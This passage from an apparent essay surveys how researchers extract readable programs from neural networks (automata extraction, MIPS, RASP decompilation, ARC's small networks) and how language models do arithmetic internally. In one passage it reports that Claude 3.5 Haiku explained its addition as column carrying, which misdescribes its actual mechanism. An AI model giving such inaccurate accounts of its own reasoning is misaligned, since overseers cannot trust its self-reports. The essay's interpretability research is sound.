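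The same gap appears in modular addition. Yip and colleagues used their integration account to prove an upper limit on the ordinary layer's error without running every input. The limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They attributed the difference to their own incomplete understanding, because they had no efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

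## Programs recovered automatically from small networks

Researchers have tried to extract programs from neural networks automatically since around 1990. The early work used recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each symbol. Researchers aimed to turn such a network into a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and uses its current state and the next symbol to determine the next state. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state. Other methods clustered similar hidden states instead. *On Computability,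 Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual method: run the network on many strings, cluster the hidden states, record which cluster each symbol most often leads to from each cluster, and merge indistinguishable clusters.

Dividing each hidden number's range into equal intervals produces far too many states. Even two intervals per number give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, in a network with 50 hidden numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on networks of that size and larger. After 1,000 seconds the search was unfinished and had often produced over 60,000 states. Their own method has the network classify chosen strings, builds the smallest machine that agrees with all the classifications, and looks for a string on which the machine and the network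 differ. It then builds a new machine that takes this string into account, and repeats. For seven standard test languages, whose machines have at most five states, the method recovered the right machine in under two seconds each time.

The method also revealed that some networks had not learned the intended rule. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the software soon found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The software never found a good machine for this network. After 178 seconds, it had produced a machine with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

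A finite-state machine can also be far longer than the algorithm it carries out, a problem that *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) calls state explosion. To repeat the bit from 20 steps ago, a program only has to store the last 20 bits, but a finite-state machine needs a separate state for every possible sequence of those bits, or about a million states. Most of this work has also used artificial languages. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) found only one early study that extracted machines from naturally occurring data, which consisted of sequences of grammatical tags.

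### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) describes MIPS, the IAIFI system that turns trained networks into Python. Writing a shorter program requires variables, which MIPS tries to find in the network's hidden state. It first looks for the smallest recurrent network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights are equivalent, because stretching or rotating the hidden state makes no difference if the other weights change to compensate. MIPS chooses a simple set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

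The next step turns the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that only takes values such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the network is in effect storing a whole number. MIPS does the same for grids in several dimensions. If the hidden states instead form two, four or eight tight clusters, MIPS treats them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 20 trillion for sixteen, so larger states would need a more efficient search.

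MIPS can now write the network as a table that lists the next state for each state and input. It looks for the simplest formula that fits the table (a search called symbolic regression) and puts the formula into a Python loop.

Binary addition shows the whole process. The network receives one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. Its hidden state has to record the digit to output and whether to carry a 1, so four states are enough. MIPS found formulas for the digit and the carry, and the program it produced is the method that children learn at school, in base 2. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than those in the tests.

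The full benchmark had 62 tasks on short lists of whole numbers. MIPS wrote a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time of the test in January 2024, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it didn't. Language models have since become far better at writing code, so this comparison is out of date. It was also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo was given three attempts and only one input list and one output list, each with ten numbers, whereas the networks that MIPS analyzed were trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether MIPS, which learned nothing from human code, could solve some tasks that a language model couldn't.

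MIPS failed mostly in two ways. In some tasks the hidden states nearly formed a regular grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, and MIPS could not find a formula even though a person could still see the pattern. In other tasks, such as finding the majority value in a list, the network stored information on a continuous scale, so there were no separate states to find. Continuous quantities are the more serious obstacle to extending MIPS to large networks, because there is no obvious reason for a large network's activations to fall into a few clusters.

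The successes also came under favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, and they extracted programs from the smallest network that worked for each remaining task. Developers don't train language models to be the smallest networks that could do their job.

### Decompiling a transformer

Transformers read the symbols of an input in parallel, so their programs need different building blocks from those of networks that read one symbol at a time. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation chooses which earlier positions to look at, "aggregate" combines what is there, and an elementwise operation transforms the result at each position separately. Researchers could already compile a RASP program into the weights of a transformer.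 *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from small transformers trained in the ordinary way to RASP programs.

The method first rewrites the transformer as an exactly equivalent program. The vector at each position starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the symbol and one for the position. An attention score multiplies the vectors at two positions, so multiplying out the sums gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes one line of the program, with its own table of numbers whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions instead of unlabeled units.

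The program grows rapidly with depth because every layer creates new variables, and the next layer has to combine all of them in pairs. According to Huang and colleagues' formula, a transformer with four attention heads per layer becomes a program of 56 lines if it has one layer, 2,016 if it has two, 165,616 if it has three and 16,201,616 if it has four. The smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would become a program of about 6 × 10³² lines. Like the decision trees for ReLU networks, this exact translation is too long to be useful until someone shortens it.

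The translation is exact only if a fixed rescaling can replace layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's vectors between steps by an amount that depends on each vector. Huang and colleagues fit the best fixed rescaling to each network and check whether this preserves the outputs.

Huang and colleagues then prune the program by causal tests. The software attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while changing the outputs as little as possible. It works in stages and on groups of lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "is the same symbol" or "is one position earlier". They count the extraction as a success if the program's answer matches the network's at every position on at least 90% of test inputs.

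For a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, pruning cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The shortened program computes each symbol's share of the string and outputs the symbol with the largest share. For a one-layer network that does the same task, pruning reduced a 56-line program to an equivalent three lines.

Another network learned to copy a list in which no symbol appears twice. In simplified notation, the recovered program is:

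```
before = the symbol one position earlier
match  = the positions where before equals the current symbol
output = the symbol at match
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14. The program looks for a position where the previous symbol is 14. It finds 23 there and writes 23. A special rule starts the copying, and another ends it when there is nothing left to copy. We can also see from the program why the symbols have to be different. If 14 appeared twice, two positions would match, and the program would have no way to choose between them.

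The table gives results for all eleven tasks of this kind. The networks trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and the middle column shows how often the best network for each task was right on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

| Task | Accuracy on long inputs | Program recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | Yes: compares the symbols' shares |
| More frequent bit | 100% | Yes: the same method |
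| More frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings | 97.9% | Yes |
| Sort a list of numbers | 100% | Yes: finds the next number up |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | Yes: adds 1 until the end |
| Copy, no repeated symbols | 99.1% | Yes: the program above |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbols | 99.6% | Yes: a similar lookup in reverse |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of symbols | 99.8% | Yes: looks up the last two symbols |
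| Copy with repeats | 0% | No |
| Parity | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 0% | No |

Some of these programs are longer than their few lines suggest. The sorting program uses a table of 22,500 entries to score each of 150 possible numbers against every number in the set. The highest scores clearly go to numbers slightly above the current one, so a person can read the table and could probably replace it with a formula. The software didn't do so, and a fair count of the program's length has to include the table.

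Different networks trained on the same task often yielded the same program. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent symbol, each starting from different random weights, and extracted the same program from all ten. This is encouraging, since networks trained on modular addition learned different algorithms, such as the clock and the pizza, although counting symbols leaves less room for variety.

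### Longer inputs and shorter programs

Length generalisation means getting inputs right that are longer than any seen in training. In the table, every network that did this yielded a program, and none of the others did. This was true even among networks that had learned the same task. Three networks could copy a list of up to 50 symbols backwards without error. Two of them were still right on over 99% of the longest lists, and both yielded programs. The third got none of the longest lists right, and the extraction failed.

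A network can get short inputs right by learning a set of special cases, each tied to particular positions, but those cases don't cover longer inputs. A rule such as "find the symbol that followed this one last time" applies at any length. A network that still works on much longer inputs has therefore probably learned something that a short program can express.

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to compute parity on strings of up to 10 bits and extracted a finite-state machine at each stage of training. The machine first grew into a complete tree of 2,047 states, one for every string. It fitted the training data but had no transitions after the tenth bit. Then states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. From then on, the network computed parity correctly for strings of any length, including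 strings of 10,000 bits in tests.

Training did not reward the network for handling longer strings. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. If two hidden states are close together and should lead to the same outputs, moving one towards the other improves its outputs, so training tends to pull them together. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if they agree on every later output in the training data, and all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. The final machine was a correct algorithm for parity, but it had more than the two states needed because the states for very short strings tended not to merge.

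The link between length generalisation and extraction has exceptions in both directions. Huang and colleagues also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Of the 14 networks that generalised to longer strings, nine yielded programs. One of the other five perfectly followed the rule that a string never contains three 0s in a row, at every length tested. Extraction failed because no fixed rescaling could replace the network's layer normalisation. That looks like a shortcoming of the method, since the rule can obviously be written as a short program. None of the ten networks tested separately on the interleaved strings generalised well, yet two yielded programs.

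Some of the failures may also occur because the program has to reproduce the network's wrong answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and looked for programs that matched them only up to that length. This time the extraction method found programs for three of the six, but not for the other three, even though those were also almost always right in that range. This is the best evidence in the study that a network can do a simple task well in a way that no short program captures, although it shows only that this extraction method didn't find one.

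MIPS recovered short programs for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks. The transformers trained on these tasks had not really learned them, and the one for addition was right only half the time even at the lengths used in training. So even when a task has a very short program that software can extract from one kind of network, another kind can learn something else.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data vary so much, but they think it may contain such programs for particular tasks. The copying program is a plausible candidate, since researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same lookup.

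### Training a network to be readable

Engineers can restrict a network from the start instead of simplifying it afterwards, an approach Connor Leahy recommends for safety. Zhang, Bi and colleagues built the Discrete Transformer this way in *Weights to Code* (2026). In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its results to one shared vector, where they can overlap. The Discrete Transformer keeps each result as a separate number in a growing list. Each attention head copies a value from a single position, and the other parts are tiny networks that usually take two numbers from the list. These choices start as weighted mixtures of options, and training gradually narrows each to one.

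Each part is then simple enough to identify separately. The software checks whether an attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value among the last few. For each tiny network, it searches for a formula that gives the same outputs. It then works backwards from the final answer, substituting formulas until only the inputs remain.

One network had to decide whether the current bit, x, differs from the previous bit, p. The program that came out was not exactly readable:

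v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. Rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network had learned a correct formula for the task but had spread it over several parts, which we could combine with ordinary algebra.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. MIPS solved 21 of the same tasks. The Discrete Transformer's program for dividing by 3 was right 67% of the time, and its program for a physics task called "magnetic" only 2%. It also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules don't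 fit the kind of formula their software looks for, so the success rate somewhat overstates how well the method works.

Zhang and colleagues say that the Discrete Transformer deliberately gives up expressive power for readability. An ordinary attention head can average over a whole text in one step, and the three-line program for the most frequent symbol depends on that step. A head in the Discrete Transformer can retrieve only one value at a time, so combining information from many positions takes many layers. Zhang and colleagues say that the number of layers may have to grow with the length of the input, and they have tested the design only on small problems. A milder restriction, which other researchers have tried on language, is to force most of a transformer's weights to zero.

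The restrictions also influence which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally calculates p + ReLU(x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the tiny networks that do arithmetic, it learned to use attention to pick out the larger number and copy it. In another task the network usually calculated each output from the two before it:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

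When they hid those two outputs, it learned a different rule that gives the same results:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

This is useful for a scientist who wants a formula of a certain kind. But it also means that a program from a Discrete Transformer is evidence of how the task can be done, not of how an ordinary transformer does it. The method can't be applied to an existing language model, so developers would have to train a new one under these restrictions and accept any loss of ability.

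### A network with 432 weights

Some much smaller networks have still not been fully explained. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all smaller than microgpt. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

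A network with 10 weights does this for lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC worked out exactly why and wrote better weights by hand, which make no mistakes at all. The handwritten network has two hidden numbers, p and q, which start at zero. For each input x, it updates both at once:

p ← ReLU(q − p + x)

q ← ReLU(p − q − x)

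The network subtracts one number from the other. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, p and q are 3 and 0 after the first input, then 2 and 0 after the second. Because p is larger than q, the network identifies the first number as the smaller. If the inputs are 5 and then 3, p and q end at 0 and 2, so it identifies the second. The trained network does nearly the same, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, which causes its rare mistakes.

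A network with 32 weights reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes it more or less understands this network too. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one of the network's 16 hidden units tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and that four others have related functions. Most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections to one another, and ARC could not say what they do.

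ARC has an unusually strict standard for a full explanation. The explanation must predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples, and it shouldn't rely on more coincidences than training could have put there. To explain the 10-weight network, ARC had to check facts about the weights that could have turned out otherwise, such as whether each one is positive or negative. ARC counts these facts as about 40 bits of information, which is plausibly as much as training had to supply. Checking cases one by one would not work for larger networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the lists they process, and the explanation would soon contain more information than the weights.

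For the 432-weight network, ARC would accept a weaker result. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as testing on random examples would with the same amount of computing. ARC says even this would be a major breakthrough for most of its larger networks. Volunteers have since described more of what the hidden units do, mainly by observing the network as it runs. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

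An earlier puzzle ended similarly. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts how Stephen Casper invited people to recover the rule that a small transformer had learned for labelling its inputs. Two researchers argued convincingly that finding pseudocode for it wasn't feasible, and Casper accepted this as a qualified solution.

ARC's standard is much harder to meet than the one Huang and colleagues use. One line of Python can find the second-largest number in a list every time. The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, so the two agree on at least 95.3% of lists. The Python line would therefore pass a 90% matching test without explaining the network. Huang and colleagues avoid such matches by deriving each program from its network's parts, but they still allow the program to differ from the network on one input in ten.

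ARC's results suggest that reading a complete algorithm from even a few hundred weights can be very hard. But Huang and colleagues extracted a three-line program from a four-layer transformer with far more weights, so the difficulty doesn't always increase with size. It seems to depend more on how tidily a network has learned its task.

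## How large language models do arithmetic

Large language models learn to predict text, and only a small part of that text is arithmetic. Addition has a known short algorithm, the column-by-column method that children learn at school, so researchers can use it to test whether a model trained on general text also learns a compact algorithm.

Language models read text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Researchers studying how models do arithmetic internally have mostly used models that treat any whole number up to several hundred as one token, so 36 is a single token rather than a 3 and a 6. In these experiments, the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

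### Thousands of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answer.

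Most of these neurons follow a rule that a person can state. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

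That figure is generous, because a neuron could pass with an overlap of just over 60% between the sums that activated it and the sums its rule covers. Removing neurons gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the sums their rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. This was true throughout training once the model could do arithmetic, so there was no sign of the sudden switch to a general method that small networks make when they learn modular addition.

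### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In each model, nine quantities described the vector for a number a well: the number itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. Stretching a circle along a line makes a helix, so they call the pattern a generalised helix. All numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

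Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's vector in GPT-J with a helix description of it, which kept about 86% of the original vector's effect on the answer. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. They identify this as the clock method from modular addition, with periods that suit decimal numbers.

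However, they did not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they concede that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix also explains addition better than it explains other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors.

### Working out 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, computes this sum. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's ordinary layers, made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable thing. They then followed how one feature influenced another, and checked the results by changing features in the real model.

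The trace for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other finds the exact last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the paths give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, but it doesn't carry a 1. It doesn't need to if its estimate of the sum is within 5 of the true value, because the correct answer is then the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit. If the true sum were 95 but the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low.

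The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because a simple unit can't respond to just one sum. Such a unit adds a contribution from each number and switches on if the total is positive. If it switches on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those totals must then be positive, so the unit will also switch on for a sum that isn't 5. Units for specific pairs avoid this problem, and later layers can combine their outputs.

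When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned this explanation from text written by people, but it doesn't add this way itself.

### One mechanism or several

These three accounts can all be true of the same network. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' narrow rules, is part of Lindsey and colleagues' last-digit path, and marks one point on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of period 10.

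We can see how the circles and the two paths fit together by scoring some possible answers to 36 + 59. As in modular addition, each circle gives a candidate the cosine of its angle from the correct position. If the four circles count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
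| Period 100 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Total | 3.81 | 1.12 | 4 | 1.12 |

The three small circles give the last digit, so they distinguish 95 from 94 and 96 but not from 85, which also ends in 5. The large circle gives the rough size, which is enough to separate 95 from 85 but barely separates it from its neighbours.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the rules and the circles belong to one mechanism. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that contribute heavily to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

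The 28 neurons look like a collection of rules when examined one at a time, but together they carry out a calculation on circles. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the answer's position. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Without them, the model shifts some probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

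The model uses the same neurons to calculate dates. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, as we would expect from circles that repeat every 100.

The account still has gaps. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to control the model's answers. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The account also does not extend to all arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

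Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, and could change one digit by intervening on its group. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periodic patterns in the number vectors of every language model they studied. In some models, though, a simple readout couldn't recover a number's remainder, so finding such patterns doesn't prove that a model calculates with them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

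### Longer numbers

The school method works for numbers of any length, so checking accuracy on longer numbers is a good test of whether a model has learned it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Every model that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

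Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one kind, the model lined up the numbers wrongly, as if one of them had shifted a few places. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

Close carries are hard for a model that writes its answer from left to right. For example, 347 + 252 is 599, but 348 + 252 is 600. Here, changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer, which the model has to write first. A method that relies on estimates would be least reliable in these cases. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise attributes wrong digits mainly to wrong carries, because the models it covers generally add the columns correctly.

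Bie and colleagues found that some models behave roughly as if each close carry had the same independent chance of going wrong. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. A model that gets each one wrong 5% of the time would get all 15 right in 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, of such sums. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold up to three digits each. A reliable column-by-column procedure wouldn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

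Models do much better when they can reason in writing before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives the percentage of answers that were correct to 15 significant digits, with the models' reasoning set to its lowest level or turned off, and then at its highest:

| Model | Addition, low | Addition, high | Multiplication, low | Multiplication, high |
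|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

A model that writes out long multiplication follows an explicit algorithm, but the steps are in the text it produces. Its weights only have to compute one small step at a time and select the next one.

Newer models have improved quickly. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still made mistakes on 127 × 82 in January 2026. In June, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplication with numbers of up to nine digits. *Are LLMs any good at mental math* reports an earlier score of 71% for GPT-4o. These tests record only the answers, so they don't show whether the newer models have a general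 method in their weights.

There is little sign that size alone leads a model to learn a small explicit algorithm for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 relies on narrow rules, as the smaller models do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that neither making a small transformer ten times larger nor training it on worked solutions led it to learn addition in the human order, starting from the units. Extra training can refine the existing mechanism without replacing it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), further training of Llama 3.1 8B made the circles in layer 18 more regular.

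How a model is trained can greatly affect how well it does arithmetic, though. In the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. One addition to the training raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99%, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful LLMs learn multiplication*. The model had learned to store partial products and retrieve them later. The network could therefore implement a good method, but standard training didn't produce one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes another small transformer that learned to represent carries explicitly when its training data had spaces between the digits. The paper suggests that large models don't do this because nothing in their training data forces them to.

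### Handing the sum to a program

For long sums, the practical solution is to let the model run code. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script when it had the option, and it did far better than any model without code. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

A model that calls a calculator still has to copy the numbers into the command correctly, and it can fail at this. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained a model to turn each sum into a calculator command. It was perfect on five-digit sums but failed on most longer ones.

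Code can't replace all of a model's arithmetic either, because much of it happens when nobody has asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in lists of academic references. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts 1995 as the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by combining the volume number with stored information about when the journal began. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A program that replaced this part of the model would also have to determine when to add and which numbers to use, and Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model does that.

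### What extraction would produce

A program that copied a model's addition would look very different from the school method. It would need thousands of rules, along with how strongly each one supports each answer. Strength matters because Nikankin and colleagues found that no fewer rules apply to the sums a model gets wrong, but those rules support the right answer slightly less. The program would also have to reproduce the model's mistakes, which for Llama 3.1 8B means about 200 wrong answers among the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. A list of all 10,000 answers might well be shorter than the rules.

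The circle method is much shorter and could fit in a dozen lines of code, but it is less faithful. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The shortest and most accurate program is `a + b`, but as with modular addition, that program doesn't come from the weights.

Tegmark hopes that AI systems will export what they have learned as code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of carrying is a good basis for an addition program, but it misdescribes how the model itself adds. A model can give a useful explanation like this when its training data contain a textbook method. It has no such method to repeat for recognising sarcasm, for example, and its account of how it does so could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

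The rules in the weights would also be harder to find for skills like this. Researchers could plot a neuron's response to all 10,000 small sums and check every answer, but nobody can list every sarcastic remark or give a rule for identifying mistaken responses. Even with their best tools, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some of those successes involve skills less exact than arithmetic. Given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and suggested asking about vision problems. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The model was therefore using a recognisable intermediate step, although many other features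 were also active.

Arithmetic may also make large models look less systematic than they are. Small errors in long sums barely increase a model's prediction error on ordinary text, so training does little to push it toward an exact method. Grammar and repeated phrases come up constantly, and the model may handle those more systematically. For example, some attention heads continue repeated phrases using the same lookup as the three-line copying program.

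## Whether large models break into readable parts

The fullest account of addition in Llama 3.1 8B covers 28 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons. Rewriting the whole model as a program would require explaining what nearly all of them do, or finding some other set of parts that people can name. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to start from.

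### Why neurons looked unreadable

Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, but they kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts share a neuron. If concepts overlap only because of this shortage, many different overlaps would work about equally well, so which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary. A program needs a named variable for each thing it tracks, and polysemantic neurons couldn't serve as those variables.

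From 2023, researchers tried to separate the overlapping concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy a layer's activations through a much wider middle layer, in which nearly all the units must be zero at any moment. For three colours stored in two numbers, it would ideally end up with three middle units, one per colour. Researchers call these units features. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an early success, a feature for God in a model with only 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, researchers had become disappointed with the method. Different teams found different features in the same model, and the "God" feature responded to almost any awe-inspiring text and to some unrelated text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, using the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.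 The method also makes it harder to extract a small algorithm, because describing a layer with many more features than it has neurons makes the description longer.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this neuron. Cammarata helped present the original evidence for superposition in 2020.

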